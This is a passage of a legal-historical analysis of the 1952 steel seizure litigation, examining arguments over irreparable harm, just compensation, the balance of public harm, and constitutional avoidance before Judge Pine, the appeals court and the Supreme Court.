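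U.S. Steel withdrew the suggestion on 29 April, the day Pine announced his decision, but within days the Supreme Court gave the companies something close to it. The government could only guess at the other companies' motives. Still, the suggestion indicates that the largest steel company could tolerate government possession for a while if its wages did not change, which makes the complaints about disrupted management less convincing.

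### Wages, prices and profits

The government argued that the companies had also exaggerated the harm from a wage increase, because they would have had to grant one anyway. This was the first thorough review of the union contracts since 1947, and the Board had described its recommendations as a "catch-up" with comparable industries, so the union would not have signed a contract without improvements. Stephens himself had told a Senate committee on 22 April that the companies were willing to agree to a package worth more than 20 cents an hour.

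The government then said that the companies' real grievance was with price control, since they had tied wages to prices all along. That grievance had its own remedy, the Industry Earnings Standard. This rule required the Office of Price Stabilization, the federal agency that regulated prices, to let an industry raise its prices if its pre-tax return on investment fell below 85 percent of the level in its best three years from 1946 to 1949.

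As a hypothetical example, suppose steelmakers had earned 20 percent a year in their best three years. The threshold for higher prices would then be 17 percent. A wage increase that cut their return from 25 percent to 18 percent would not entitle them to higher prices, but one that cut it to 15 percent would. The government noted that 1947 to 1949 had been the industry's most profitable years since the First World War, so the standard was fairly generous.

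The government concluded that the companies had no irreparable loss. If their profits stayed above the level that the price-control program treated as fair, they had lost only profits beyond that level. If their profits fell below it, they could apply for a price increase. They could also challenge a refusal in court, although they would first have to withdraw from the voluntary agreement that then governed steel prices and wait for the agency to issue a regulation.

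The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. A price ceiling limits what a company may charge its customers, but that does not entitle an official to give its workers whatever the company earns above some level. If Sawyer had no authority over the mills, a $10 million loss caused by his orders was still a harm to the company, however profitable it remained.

Price relief was also less certain in practice than on paper. According to Stephens, Ellis Arnall, who directed the agency, had testified on 16 April that he would not approve a price increase based on the Board's package. The government replied that Arnall had definitely offered an increase of about $3 a ton under an amendment to the price-control law. By Stephens's figures, the Board's package would have cost 19.6 cents per hour of labor between April and June. At 20 hours of labor per ton of steel, that came to roughly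 $3.90 a ton. The offer would therefore have covered about three quarters of the direct cost at first, and a smaller share as later parts of the package took effect. Stephens expected that cost to reach $6 a ton by 1953.

But the companies' trouble in getting higher prices did not make their wage costs hard to measure. In an affidavit meant to show how serious the harm was, Stephens had put a dollar figure on nearly all of the Board's recommendations, from paid holidays to extra pay for night shifts. The government cited the affidavit as proof that a court could measure the same losses and order payment for them.

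### The next bargain with the union

The companies' best argument concerned their unsigned contract with the union. More than 100 issues were open between U.S. Steel and the union, and Stephens understood from press reports that Sawyer would deal with only six of them, all about wages and benefits. Stephens, who had negotiated with the union since 1942, swore that he had never offered to settle any issue except on condition that the two sides resolved all the others.

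A company in wage bargaining agrees to higher pay in exchange for something else. U.S. Steel, for example, wanted more control over how it directed its workforce and wanted to go ahead with a program of incentive pay. If Sawyer granted the pay increase himself, the company would bear the cost, get nothing in return, and have less to offer when it bargained over everything else.

It also could not expect to reverse the increase once the government left. The union had already told the Supreme Court that the companies would then have to bargain over the "then current wages and working conditions." The companies worried that federal labor law would not let them restore the old terms without bargaining first. Stephens added that U.S. Steel had not made a general wage cut in 15 years. There was also a precedent in the 1946 coal seizure, when mine owners had to take on the government's agreement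 with the miners before they could have their mines back.

The government replied that this happens in any seizure meant to end a strike. It quoted *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), where the Supreme Court had said that the United States "substituted itself for the private employer" in matters that the mine operators used to settle by bargaining. This is true, but it does not make the loss measurable. The government also argued that some wage increase was inevitable. That makes the loss smaller, but a court would still have to compare the contract the companies eventually signed with the one they would have signed if Sawyer had never intervened.

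The companies had a precedent for treating this kind of loss as irreparable. In *American Federation of Labor v. Watson* (1946), Florida's attorney general had read a provision of the state constitution as outlawing the *closed shop*, in which an employer hires only union members. He threatened to prosecute unions and employers and sued to cancel the charters of several corporations. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the disruption to collective bargaining would be so serious that trying to measure it in money would be futile.

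*Watson* supports the companies' general point that government interference can damage a bargaining relationship in ways a court cannot value in money. But the threat in Florida was larger, because it would have ended closed-shop agreements across the state, with criminal penalties. The justices also did not settle the constitutional dispute or order a permanent injunction. They told the lower court to keep the case open until the Florida courts had decided what the provision meant.

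The companies also relied on *Watson* to resist the union shop. They said that if Sawyer imposed one, it would irreversibly change their relations with their employees, and that no court could value that change in money. The government replied that compulsory membership was the employees' concern and not the companies', whatever principles the companies held. It also said that the Board had left the two sides to choose among several forms of union security. One of them, the Rand formula, would simply end the "free ride" of workers who benefited from the union's contract without supporting it.

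The government's argument was stronger on the union shop than on wages. Sawyer had publicly promised wage increases, but according to press reports that Stephens cited, he meant to leave the union shop alone. Stephens complained that this would leave the union's demand unresolved, which makes it hard to treat the union shop as an imminent threat.

### What a court would have paid

The government's "short answer" to doubts that money would be enough was that all property is subject to eminent domain, so just compensation was adequate by definition.

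But just compensation can be much less than what an owner loses. The companies quoted *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), in which the Supreme Court said that courts in federal condemnation cases refuse evidence of lost profits, damage to goodwill and the cost of relocating. They also cited *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) to show that the Fifth Amendment does not require compensation for business losses and other indirect damage. Compensation is usually the market value of what the government takes, which for a temporary taking is normally the rent the property would have fetched.

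*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) shows that compensation for a temporary taking may not cover all of an owner's losses. The Army took over a family company's laundry to wash for military personnel. By the U.S. Supreme Court's account, most of the 180 employees stayed and one of the owners remained as operating manager, but the company had no other plant and had to suspend its own business. The Court allowed compensation for the company's trade routes because a buyer would have paid for them, so goodwill is not always excluded. But the owner bears the loss of any value that the property has only to that owner. The Court called this "part of the burden of common citizenship," in the text reproduced by OpenJurist.

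The steel companies fared better than the laundry because they kept their plants and customers and did not have to move, so goodwill and relocation costs would hardly have mattered. But compensation might not have covered their weakened position in the next negotiation. Nobody can sell or rent out a bargaining position, and a court awarding market value tends to leave out that kind of indirect loss.

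Wages paid during the seizure were more promising, because the Supreme Court had recently upheld an award for them. The government had held the Pewee Coal Company's mine in Tennessee from 1 May to 12 October 1943 to avert a national strike. The mine lost $36,128.96 in that period, of which the Court of Claims awarded the company $2,241.26, mainly for wage payments that the War Labor Board had ordered. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, Black (1951) announced the Supreme Court's judgment upholding the award. All nine justices agreed that there had been a taking. The government had flown flags and posted notices at the mine, as it would at the steel mills, and Black refused to treat this as a sham. But the justices split four to one to four over how to measure the compensation.

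Black and three others reasoned that when the government takes over a business it becomes the proprietor, with a right to the profits and a duty to bear the losses. The government therefore incurred the expense when it raised wages, and it was "immaterial" that the company might have lost even more without the seizure. Justice Reed, who agreed with Black only about the result, thought the government should pay for losses that its own acts had added, and he accepted the lower court's finding that neither law nor business had required the extra wages. Justice Burton and three others would have awarded nothing. They saw no proof that the seizure had cost the company any money, because nobody had shown that the company could have reopened without making the same concessions, or what a longer strike would have cost it.

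Stephens's estimates give a rough idea of what this split would have meant for U.S. Steel. He estimated that the Board's package would cost the company $100.4 million in 1952 for all employees at the seized properties, including $72.5 million for the production and maintenance workers directly involved. Because some of the increases would not start until July, he put the cost for April through June at $23.0 million. The seizure lasted 55 of that quarter's 91 days, from 9 April to 2 June. If Sawyer had imposed the whole package on the first day without backdating it, U.S. Steel would have paid about $13.9 million more in wages and benefits during the seizure.

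| Justices in *Pewee* | What the government owes | U.S. Steel's recovery in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Black and three others | The expenses it incurs as proprietor | $13.9 million, if a profitable company can claim them |
| Reed | Costs that the owner would not otherwise have had | Between nothing and $13.9 million |
| Burton and three others | Loss that the owner proves after allowing for the strike | Nothing, unless U.S. Steel would have done better without the seizure |

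The first row has a qualification because Pewee's mine lost money and the steel mills almost certainly would not. The government argued that this difference had mattered to Black's group. If the United States was really the proprietor, it could also have claimed the mills' profits for the 55 days, although it would then have owed the companies a fair price for the use of their property. Black allowed for an agreement that the owner would keep the profits and bear the losses, but such an agreement would have been hard to find at U.S. Steel, whose president had accepted his appointment as operating manager only under protest.

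The result of Reed's test would have depended on what U.S. Steel would have paid anyway. The company had offered more than 20 cents an hour, and by Stephens's figures the Board's package cost 19.6 cents an hour in that quarter. Government lawyers could have argued that Sawyer had added nothing to the company's costs. The company would have answered that its offer was conditional on settling all the other issues at the same time.

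Stephens thought the true cost would be about double his figures, because the prices of what U.S. Steel bought had tended to rise with its wages. The government objected that he had shown only that the two rose together, not that one caused the other. The objection seems fair, and suppliers' prices would hardly have responded within 55 days anyway, so the example leaves out any increase in them.

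The same nine justices who had split in *Pewee* in April 1951 heard the steel case thirteen months later. *Time* had reported that the decision exposed the government to claims for millions of dollars, but no single theory of compensation had five votes. The government cited *Pewee* to show that a court would compensate the companies for a wage increase, and a few pages later it relied on the dissenters to argue that a wage increase would not harm them. These positions are consistent, since an owner with no loss needs no compensation. But they showed what the companies would face in the Court of Claims. The government would ask how long a strike would have lasted and what settlement would have ended it, and nobody could know. The government's own argument about the strike thus strengthened the companies' argument that a damages claim that depends on such guesses is not an adequate remedy.

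The later history of the same mine suggests that a court would have found a way to award the steel companies something. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1958), before the U.S. Court of Claims, the company sought payment for three more seizures between 1943 and 1947, during which it had lost $71,740.30. The court could not award rent, partly because nobody would have rented a mine whose workers were likely to be on strike. It decided that the five justices in the earlier majority had at least agreed that the company could recover the cost of benefits the government had ordered, so it awarded $4,145.48 plus interest. Under that rule U.S. Steel would have had a good claim to its $13.9 million, though payment might have been slow, since Pewee waited about 14 years to be paid for the first of those three seizures.

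All these measures stop on the day the owner gets the property back. If the new wages had stayed in force after 2 June, U.S. Steel would have paid about $65 million more under the package by the end of 1952, and Stephens put the cost for 1953 at $141 million. The company would doubtless have agreed to some of this in an ordinary settlement, but nobody could say how much. The unknown remainder was the companies' strongest claim to irreparable harm, and it was much larger than anything they might have lost during the seizure.

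### Judge Pine's finding

In its *Brief for Petitioner*, the government complained that Judge Pine had stated without explanation that "the records show that monetary recovery would be inadequate." Appeals courts normally defer to a trial judge who has watched the witnesses, but Pine had heard none. He had the same complaints and affidavits as the justices, so the government argued that they could judge as well as he could whether money would be an adequate remedy.

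The complaint was fair. Pine could have cited Stephens on the bargaining position or Parsons on the Fairless Works, but cited neither. The government had also had little chance to answer their affidavits. U.S. Steel filed both on 24 April, the day the hearing opened, and Sawyer's lawyers received copies only at the lunch recess. They told the Supreme Court that they were ready to dispute many of the companies' statements and would make the companies prove their injuries if the case went back for trial.

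## Weighing the companies' harm against the war effort

The government had a fallback argument for judges who thought the companies' harm was irreparable. Its *Brief for Petitioner* argued that the injury to the public from an injunction would outweigh any injury to the companies. Under this argument, a company could be denied an injunction even if it could never recover compensation. Judge Holtzoff had accepted a version of the argument on 9 April, as had five appeals judges at the end of the month. The government also had much better evidence for it than for its claims about compensation.

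### The officials' evidence

The U.S. Supreme Court record contains affidavits that ten officials swore for the government. Two officials described the wage dispute, and the other eight predicted what would happen if the mills stopped.

Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, swore that a prolonged stoppage would be catastrophic. Weapons and other military goods used 13.5 percent of the country's carbon steel, about a third of its alloy and stainless steel, and 84 percent of its superalloys. Truce talks were under way in Korea and the front was fairly stable, but American troops were holding it by firing a lot of artillery ammunition. For some important weapons, the Army had authorized 60 percent more ammunition per gun than in the Second World War, and Lovett said this was saving soldiers' lives. Ammunition production used 35 percent of the national output of one form of steel, and 80 percent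 of that ammunition went to Korea. Allied forces in Europe and Asia also relied on American industry for much of their equipment.

Lovett disclosed that the government had already stretched out its rearmament by about a year for economic and financial reasons. He meant that the schedule could not absorb more delay. But because the government had accepted a year's delay for those reasons, it is harder to regard a further few weeks as intolerable.

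Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was worried about the new plants being built to make material for atomic weapons, including those at Savannah River, Paducah and Fernald. The sites had unusually little steel in stock, and officials were already issuing special orders every day to get deliveries through. Dean said a long interruption would cause delays that nobody could make up.

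Henry Fowler's predictions are the easiest to test. He ran the National Production Authority, which allocated scarce materials, and he estimated that a strike would cut the supply of iron and steel products by about 90 percent. He predicted that production of some types of ammunition would slow immediately, that makers of heavy power equipment would stop shipping it within one to three weeks, and that a single week without steel could delay engines and turbines by a month. He believed an eight-week strike would paralyze production of nearly all military weapons and equipment containing steel.

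The other affidavits dealt with oil pipelines, power stations, coal mines, railroads and ships. Much of the harm in them was delay to civilian projects with some connection to defense. Sawyer estimated that a ten-day strike would cause the loss of 1,500 of the 6,000 miles of highway work under way that quarter. One project was an Atlanta expressway that would take workers to an aircraft plant.

Sawyer also weakened the government's case by assuming in his highway estimates that the military and the Atomic Energy Commission would probably still get all the steel they needed that quarter, while other users went short. According to Fowler's figures, the industry had shipped about 6.4 million tons in February, of which about 936,000 tons went directly to military and atomic uses. If a tenth of production survived a strike, there would be about 640,000 tons a month, or roughly two thirds of what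 those uses required. Some of it might be the wrong kind of steel, as Fowler acknowledged, and none would be left for the power plants and machine-tool makers that the arms factories depended on.

The government called the affidavits "uncontested", and no company lawyer had cross-examined the officials. Fowler admitted that he lacked complete information about manufacturers' steel stocks, which would largely determine how soon production stopped.

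### The precedents on the public interest

The government relied on *Yakus*, the wartime price-control case, and on *Virginian Railway Co. v. System Federation* (1937). In *Yakus*, the Supreme Court had said that a court could withhold an injunction until it finally decided the case, even if the delay was hard on the plaintiff, when the injunction might damage a public interest in a way that no injunction bond could make good. A plaintiff posts this bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong.

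This passage fits the steel case well, but it only justifies making a plaintiff wait, while the government was asking the justices to dismiss the suits. The companies replied that the passage was not part of what *Yakus* decided. They added that there was little left to wait for, since both sides now wanted a final ruling on the seizure.

In *Virginian Railway* the Court had said that courts of equity may go much further, both in granting and in refusing relief, when the public interest is involved than when a dispute is purely private. It upheld an order requiring a railroad to negotiate with its workers' union. Congress had already declared the public interest in such negotiation by passing the Railway Labor Act. In *Yakus*, too, Congress had decided that courts should not suspend price controls during a legal challenge to them.

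Neither case establishes what a court should do when the President alone has identified the public interest and the plaintiff denies that he had the power to act on it. Justice Frankfurter later objected that the government's argument would shield almost any emergency power from challenge.

### Judge Pine's balance

Judge Pine was not sure that he had to weigh the harms. He had concluded that the seizure was illegal, and no evidence at a trial could change his mind, so he saw no reason to make the companies wait for one. But he weighed the harms in case it was necessary.

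He began with the government's prediction of disaster, which he said would come true only if the union struck despite the damage to the country, the Taft-Hartley Act proved inadequate, and Congress failed to act. The 1947 act let the President appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid a dangerous strike for up to 80 days while the two sides negotiated. Truman had not used it in this dispute.

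The union disproved the first of Pine's doubts almost at once by walking out before he had signed his orders.

The government defended its decision not to use the Taft-Hartley Act. Holmes Baldridge, Sawyer's lawyer, told Pine that the union had postponed its strike four times and waited 99 days, longer than the Act would have required. Truman had written to the Senate that another inquiry would be futile, and that it would be unfair to keep the workers on their old wages for another 80 days. These are good reasons to doubt that the Act would have settled the dispute, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would have kept the mills open for 80 days. Truman was not certain that it would have done that either. Another 80 days of steel would have been valuable in the balance of harms even without a settlement, because Congress could have used the time to pass a law.

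It was uncertain whether Congress would pass legislation. On 9 April Truman had invited it to choose a different course. The government's brief cited more than two dozen bills, amendments and resolutions from the weeks around the seizure, but Congress had not enacted a solution. Pine took a respectable view of a judge's role but did not estimate how likely Congress was to act. He said he was unwilling to assume that it would fail in its duty, because he believed that the Constitution's procedures were adequate for emergencies.

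Pine also thought that even if a strike came, "with all its awful results", it would injure the public less than a court's timid acceptance that there might be some basis for unlimited executive power. He believed that refusing the injunction would imply that acceptance and undermine public confidence in constitutional government.

A judge can refuse an injunction without accepting the defendant's view of the law. Holtzoff had refused the restraining orders without approving the seizure. The companies had also asked for a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything, so a court could in principle have declared the seizure illegal and left Sawyer in charge of the mills.

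That compromise would probably not have kept the steel coming. When the government asked the appeals court for a stay, it argued that ruling its possession unlawful amounted to ruling that the workers could lawfully strike. If so, a ruling that the seizure was illegal would have threatened production even if the courts had not ordered Sawyer to leave. To prevent the harm described in the affidavits, the government needed the courts to say nothing about legality until the emergency ended.

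The two sides argued about harm to the public again on 30 April, when Pine had to set the injunction bond. Baldridge said the damage from a wrongful injunction would be "incalculable." Pine asked whether he meant damage to Sawyer personally, since Sawyer was the defendant. Sawyer would not lose his salary or have to pay a lawyer, so Pine set the bond at $100. The bond was this low because the companies had sued an official instead of the government, and it illustrates the problem in *Yakus*. Most of the harm from a mistaken injunction would have fallen on people who were not parties to the case, and no realistic bond could have compensated them.

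### Keeping the mills but freezing the wages

The freeze on employment terms that U.S. Steel requested could have avoided most of the harm on both sides. The government would have kept control of the mills, steel production would have continued, and the company would not have faced the wage increase that threatened its bargaining position.

Besides complaining that the request was one-sided, Baldridge argued that a wage freeze might cause the strike it was supposed to avoid. Three unofficial strikes had already occurred during the seizure. He guessed that the union might feel free to strike if a court froze wages because the seizure might be unlawful, and the government would then have no clear legal way to stop it.

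Pine turned U.S. Steel down for a different reason. He thought the whole seizure was illegal, so he could not consistently issue an order that treated part of it as possibly valid. He offered the company the same injunction as the others if it withdrew its request. His refusal followed logically from his view of the law, but it meant he never considered whether a freeze would have done less damage than a full injunction.

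The appeals court stayed Pine's injunctions by five votes to four, and the majority gave its reasons on 2 May. Edgerton and colleagues quoted *United States v. Russell* (1871), a case about the government's use of private steamboats during the Civil War. The Supreme Court said in that case that an official may take private property in cases of extreme necessity in wartime or when public danger is imminent. It said the emergency gives the official that right, but the emergency must be proved and the government must pay in full.

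The five judges said there was at least a serious question whether Pine was right, but they did not decide that the affidavits proved such an emergency. They then weighed the officials' emphatic evidence about national security against the companies' possible "monetary loss", which the government had conceded it would have to pay for.

*Russell* supports the idea that a President can sometimes act before Congress does. It gives less support to the claim that the steel emergency left Truman no alternative, because the companies argued that Congress had already provided one in the Taft-Hartley Act. The majority did not mention that Act, and it described the companies' harm only as lost money, without discussing their position in the next round of bargaining.

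This omission mattered because Sawyer was close to changing the wages. On 1 May the companies asked the court to forbid any change in employment terms during the stay, unless the company concerned agreed to the change or it came from a collective bargaining agreement. They told the judges that Sawyer's lawyers had refused to promise even a short delay. The majority rejected the condition. The four dissenters thought the government had shown nothing that justified a stay, but they wanted any stay to include the condition.

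Two days later the U.S. Supreme Court imposed almost the same condition, and all nine justices supported it.

| Decision | Who controlled the mills | Whether Sawyer could change wages | Main interest protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzoff, 9 April | Sawyer | Yes | Steel production |
| Pine, 30 April | The companies | No | The companies' property and bargaining position |
| Appeals court, 30 April and 1 May | Sawyer | Yes | Steel production, and the higher courts' chance to decide |
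| Supreme Court, 3 May | Sawyer | Only if the companies and the union agreed | Steel production and the companies' bargaining position |

The mills ran under the Supreme Court's order until 2 June, so Baldridge's fear that a freeze would set off another national strike did not come true in those four weeks. But the compromise kept the workers on their old wages. In its brief, the United Steelworkers of America urged the justices to decide as quickly as possible and avoid prolonging "the status now obtaining." The arrangement was tolerable for a month but might not have lasted through a long trial and an appeal.

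### The strike of June and July

The workers went on strike again after the decision on 2 June and stayed out until 24 July. The strike lasted 53 days, three days short of the eight weeks in Fowler's forecast.

The strike reduced steel supplies as much as the officials had feared. If it cut shipments by 90 percent, as Fowler expected, his February figures imply a loss of about 10.5 million tons of finished steel. National production figures are consistent with a loss on that scale. American mills made about 93 million tons of raw steel in 1952, down from about 105 million in 1951.

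The strike also affected the supply of arms. The Army reportedly closed its largest shell plant in July for lack of steel, and Lovett said that no enemy bombing could have put so many steel plants out of action for so long. He and Fowler had predicted this kind of damage for ammunition. But one closed plant, even the largest, is much less than the paralysis of nearly all weapons production. Lovett was also not a neutral judge of whether his warning had been right.

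The affidavits were not necessarily wrong just because the front in Korea did not collapse and the fighting ended with an armistice a year later. Lovett had warned that large-scale combat could resume at any time, and that risk could have been serious even though the front held. Fowler's forecast was about lost production, so a fair test would compare the output of particular weapons with what the factories would have made without a strike. It would also have to account for the steel made while the mills ran through most of April and May, since manufacturers may have entered June with more in stock than they had when he swore his affidavit.

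Pine's expectations were not very accurate either. On 10 June Truman asked Congress for a law that would let him seize the mills. Congress did not pass one and asked him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead, which he never did. The mills stayed shut for more than seven weeks, although the constitutional procedures that Pine trusted were all available.

Truman's refusal to use the Act also makes it harder to blame the whole loss on the injunction. He had a lawful way to seek up to 80 days of steel production, and he did not try it even after the courts had ruled out the seizure. His refusal does not prove that he doubted his officials' warnings, because he had explained in April why he thought the Act was unfair to the workers and might not work.

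## The request to leave the constitutional question undecided

The government asked the courts to deny the injunction without deciding whether the President could seize a steel mill. They could do this if the companies could collect enough money afterwards, or if granting the injunction would harm the country more than denying it would harm the companies. Leaving a constitutional question undecided when a case can be settled on another ground is called *constitutional avoidance*.

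Edgerton and four other appeals judges had already stayed Judge Pine's injunctions without deciding whether the seizure was legal. They granted the stay because of the promised compensation and the danger to national security.

The government's argument about the war effort supported this request better than its argument that the companies' harm was reparable. The reparable-harm argument partly assumed that the companies could be paid, and a court might have had to decide whether the seizure was lawful to know whether they could. A judge could accept all of the Secretary of Defense's affidavit without having any opinion about the President's powers. The request to avoid the constitutional question therefore rested mostly on the balance of harms.

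### The order in which Pine decided

Pine had called the legality of the seizure the fundamental issue and said that it "should be decided first." He considered harm and payment only afterwards. The government charged in its *Brief for Petitioner* that he had used his constitutional ruling as a "springboard" to the rest of his decision. The charge was accurate, since his view that the seizure was illegal was enough for him to reject the payment argument and weighed heavily in his balance of harms.

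The government cited *Alma Motor Co. v. Timken-Detroit Axle Co.* (1946) on the order in which a court should consider the questions before it. The Supreme Court had said in that case that a court should answer only the non-constitutional question if doing so would make the constitutional one unnecessary, and that lower courts should follow the same rule.

The government said the rule applied especially to preliminary injunctions, and cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mayo v. Lakeland Highlands Canning Co.* (1940). Florida had set a minimum price of 32 cents a box for grapefruit. Canners who said growers were offering them fruit for 12 to 25 cents sued to stop the state from enforcing the minimum. The trial court held the statute unconstitutional and granted a temporary injunction. The Supreme Court called this a serious error, because at that stage the trial court should have asked only whether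 the canners had raised serious questions about the law and would suffer irreparable damage before a final hearing.

*Mayo* counts against Pine because he went further than a judge needs to on a preliminary motion and gave no facts to support his one-line finding of irreparable harm. The Court in *Mayo* had stressed the importance of explicit findings.

But *Mayo* does not lead to the result the government wanted. Under its test, a judge can *grant* an injunction without deciding the constitutional question. Pine could have written that the companies had raised serious doubts about the seizure, explained why money would not repair their harm, struck the balance in their favor, and signed the same orders. The companies made this their fallback position. They told the justices that serious doubt and irreparable harm were enough to keep the injunctions in force even if the Court thought it too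 early for a final ruling. (The Supreme Court eventually agreed with Pine that the question was ready for decision.)

The government took its reasons for avoiding the constitutional question from *Rescue Army v. Municipal Court* (1947). A Los Angeles court was trying an officer of a religious charity for breaking the city's rules on collecting donations. He and the charity argued that the rules violated their freedom of religion. The U.S. Supreme Court had jurisdiction but declined to decide the issue, partly because the rules cross-referenced one another in such complicated ways. The Court said it followed a "policy of strict necessity" in constitutional cases.

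The government quoted at length the Court's reasons for this policy. A constitutional ruling affects people outside the case and is hard to reverse. Courts owe some respect to other branches' views of those branches' powers, and must stay within their own powers. They also have few means of enforcing their decisions.

The worry about how a constitutional ruling would affect people outside the case was a serious one in 1952. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the government warned that Pine's ruling would obstruct executive action of any kind in unforeseen emergencies. A ruling about the steel companies' evidence of harm would not have had that effect.

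The worry about enforcement had very little basis, because Truman had said publicly that he would obey the Supreme Court. Respect for the other branches is the hardest of these reasons to apply. A court that declines to strike down a statute usually respects both Congress and the President who signed it. But the companies complained that Truman had used a power belonging to Congress. If they were right, a court that let the seizure continue out of respect for the President would have sided with him against Congress.

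### Enjoining Sawyer and enjoining the President

The government also argued that an injunction against Sawyer was in effect an order to Truman. It relied on *Mississippi v. Johnson*, in which the Supreme Court, just after the Civil War, refused to let Mississippi sue President Andrew Johnson to stop him from carrying out the Reconstruction Acts. The government reasoned that if a court could not enjoin a President from carrying out an act of Congress, then "with equal logic" it could not enjoin him from using powers he claims under the Constitution.

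The companies had sued Sawyer to avoid this problem. In a footnote, the government replied that it was "by no means clear" that a court could enjoin a department head from carrying out the President's express orders. It regarded the distinction between suing the United States and suing its officer as a fiction, and said such theories would fail if a President did the job himself.

In the district court, Sawyer's lawyers used *Mississippi v. Johnson* to argue that the courts had no power to issue the injunction. In their Supreme Court brief, they claimed only that the courts' power to do so was uncertain and delicate enough to be a "compelling reason" for leaving the companies to sue for damages. This was easier to defend because the government no longer had to prove that Sawyer was immune. But it also made the argument depend on whether the companies could win a damages suit, which was in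 doubt.

Pine had answered that nobody had sued the President, and that the Supreme Court had often allowed injunctions against executive officers who acted without authority. The companies also cited two recent cases that closely fit their situation.

In *Williams v. Fanning* (1947), a plaintiff sued a local postmaster to stop him from carrying out a fraud order issued by the Postmaster General. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiff did not have to sue the Postmaster General too, because an order against the local postmaster would give him all the relief he needed. An order against Sawyer would likewise have returned the mills without requiring Truman to do anything.

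In the other, *Land v. Dollar* (1947), the Court said that officials who exceed their authority may be liable as wrongdoers. When they unlawfully seize or hold property that its owner could recover by an ordinary lawsuit, the owner "is not relegated to the Court of Claims to recover a money judgment." This passage countered the government's points about both suing officers and money. But a court that relied on it would still have had to decide whether Sawyer had exceeded his authority, which was the question the government wanted it to avoid.

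The companies also distinguished *Mississippi v. Johnson*, in which the President was the named defendant and was carrying out a statute. They compared their suit to an ordinary challenge to a statute, which nobody regards as a suit to restrain Congress. They cited *Little v. Barreme*, in which the Marshall Court made a navy captain pay damages for a seizure even though he had followed the President's instructions.

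The companies had a much stronger argument on this point. A President cannot operate dozens of steel companies himself, so the government's example of a President who does the job in person has little bearing on a large seizure. If an express order from the President protected everyone who carried it out, he could shield almost any seizure from an injunction by signing the order himself.

### Asking for a decision and asking for none

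The government asked the justices to rule quickly but also to leave the constitutional question undecided. In its petition of 2 May, it argued that the uncertainty created by Pine's ruling required "immediate resolution" of the substantive issues. On the next page, it complained that he had decided a constitutional question he should have left alone. The petition's first question for the Court was whether the President had the power to seize the mills, and its second was whether Pine should have reached that question.

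The constitutional question was the government's best reason for skipping the court of appeals. The government told the justices that the union had called the strike fifteen minutes after Pine filed his opinion, and that by midnight about 650,000 workers had walked out of plants that made 95 percent of the country's steel. It believed they walked out because Pine's ruling meant that they no longer worked for the United States. A stay could only be a "stop-gap", since everyone's rights would remain uncertain until the case ended.

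The companies used this against Sawyer in their *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondents*. They said that his lawyer "moves in two directions at once" because he wanted Sawyer free of legal restraint for the months a final decision might take, yet admitted that a stay would settle nothing.

The government said in its brief that it would be "desirous of an immediate decision" on the constitutional question, but that the Court's settled practice obliged it to discuss the other grounds first. This explanation is reasonable, since lawyers often argue in the alternative and it would have been odd for the government to cite the Court's rule of avoidance and then ignore it.

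The explanation also fits the government's interests, since it could sincerely want a decision in its favor and still prefer no decision to a loss. The best outcome for the government was a ruling that the seizure was lawful, which would have made it clear that the workers could not strike, and the worst was a ruling that the seizure was unlawful. A reversal on remedial grounds lay in between, because it would have removed Pine's opinion without deciding whether the seizure was lawful.

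But a reversal that left the constitutional question undecided would not have ended the uncertainty that the government gave as its reason for haste, because the steelworkers would still not have known whether they were lawfully government employees. The government never explained how one ruling could both avoid the constitutional question and provide the answer it urgently wanted.

Neither side opposed immediate review by the Supreme Court. The companies had won before Judge Pine, but they filed their own petition because the appeals court's stay had left their mills under government control. In its *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondent*, the government said it had no objection and asked only that the justices leave the stay as it was, without adding a freeze on wages.

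Justices Burton and Frankfurter would have refused both petitions. In a short memorandum that Frankfurter joined, Burton wrote that the constitutional issue deserved "all of the wisdom that our judicial process makes available", and that soundness mattered more than speed. He thought the country was entitled to have the appeals court consider the case first, which would take little time and would let the companies, the union and the government think about their own responsibilities.

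Burton asked for a slower decision and did not suggest that the courts should leave the constitutional question unanswered. He was right that the case was moving unusually fast, and the only appellate opinion was the brief one explaining the stay.

But delay would have hurt the companies. Burton noted that if the Supreme Court had refused the petitions, it would not have considered the terms of the stay. The appeals court's stay, which let Sawyer change wages, would have continued until that court ordered otherwise. Once a majority had voted to take the case, Burton and Frankfurter joined the order that stopped Sawyer from changing wages.

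### Who keeps the property while the courts wait

The Court in *Rescue Army* only postponed the question. Justice Rutledge dismissed the appeal without prejudice to any constitutional issues that might arise later in the municipal court. The officer still had to face trial, but he could raise the same objections there, and the delay did not weaken them.

The delay had more serious consequences in *Mayo*. The trial court granted its injunction in April 1939, and the Supreme Court reversed it in February 1940. In a separate opinion, Frankfurter pointed out that the injunction, which the Court now held should never have been granted, had suspended Florida's law for a whole marketing season. The canners went that season without the price floor even though they lost the appeal.

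In the steel case, whoever held the mills in the meantime would have had the same advantage. Everyone claimed to be preserving the status quo, but they dated it differently. Pine meant the situation before the seizure, while the government meant the situation before Pine's ruling, when Sawyer had possession of the mills. By May the companies were asking the Supreme Court at least to keep wages and working conditions unchanged. Even a court that avoided the constitutional question had to choose among these positions.

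If the courts had chosen the government's version, they would probably never have decided the constitutional question. Truman's order required Sawyer to return each plant once possession was no longer necessary for defense and the plant's future operation seemed assured. In practice, that meant once the labor dispute was over, and Sawyer could help end it by granting a wage increase. The companies would then have had their mills back, with the new wages in place, and a court would probably have dismissed their suits as *moot*, meaning that there was no longer a seizure to stop.

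The government offered *Dakota Coal Co. v. Fraser* as a model of judicial restraint. In that case, a federal judge named Amidon refused to enjoin North Dakota's adjutant general, who was acting for the governor in a crisis. Amidon wrote that an injunction would define the governor's powers, and that he was unwilling to "strip the Governor of his power to protect society." In refusing, he assumed that the governor had the power in dispute, so his decision was hardly neutral. An appeals court later vacated it as moot.

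A suit in the Court of Claims might have raised the constitutional question again, but only if that court had to decide whether the seizure was authorized, and its ruling would have come too late to return the mills. If the court could award compensation without deciding that, as the government argued, the companies would have been paid without any ruling on whether the seizure was legal, and a later President could have done the same thing.

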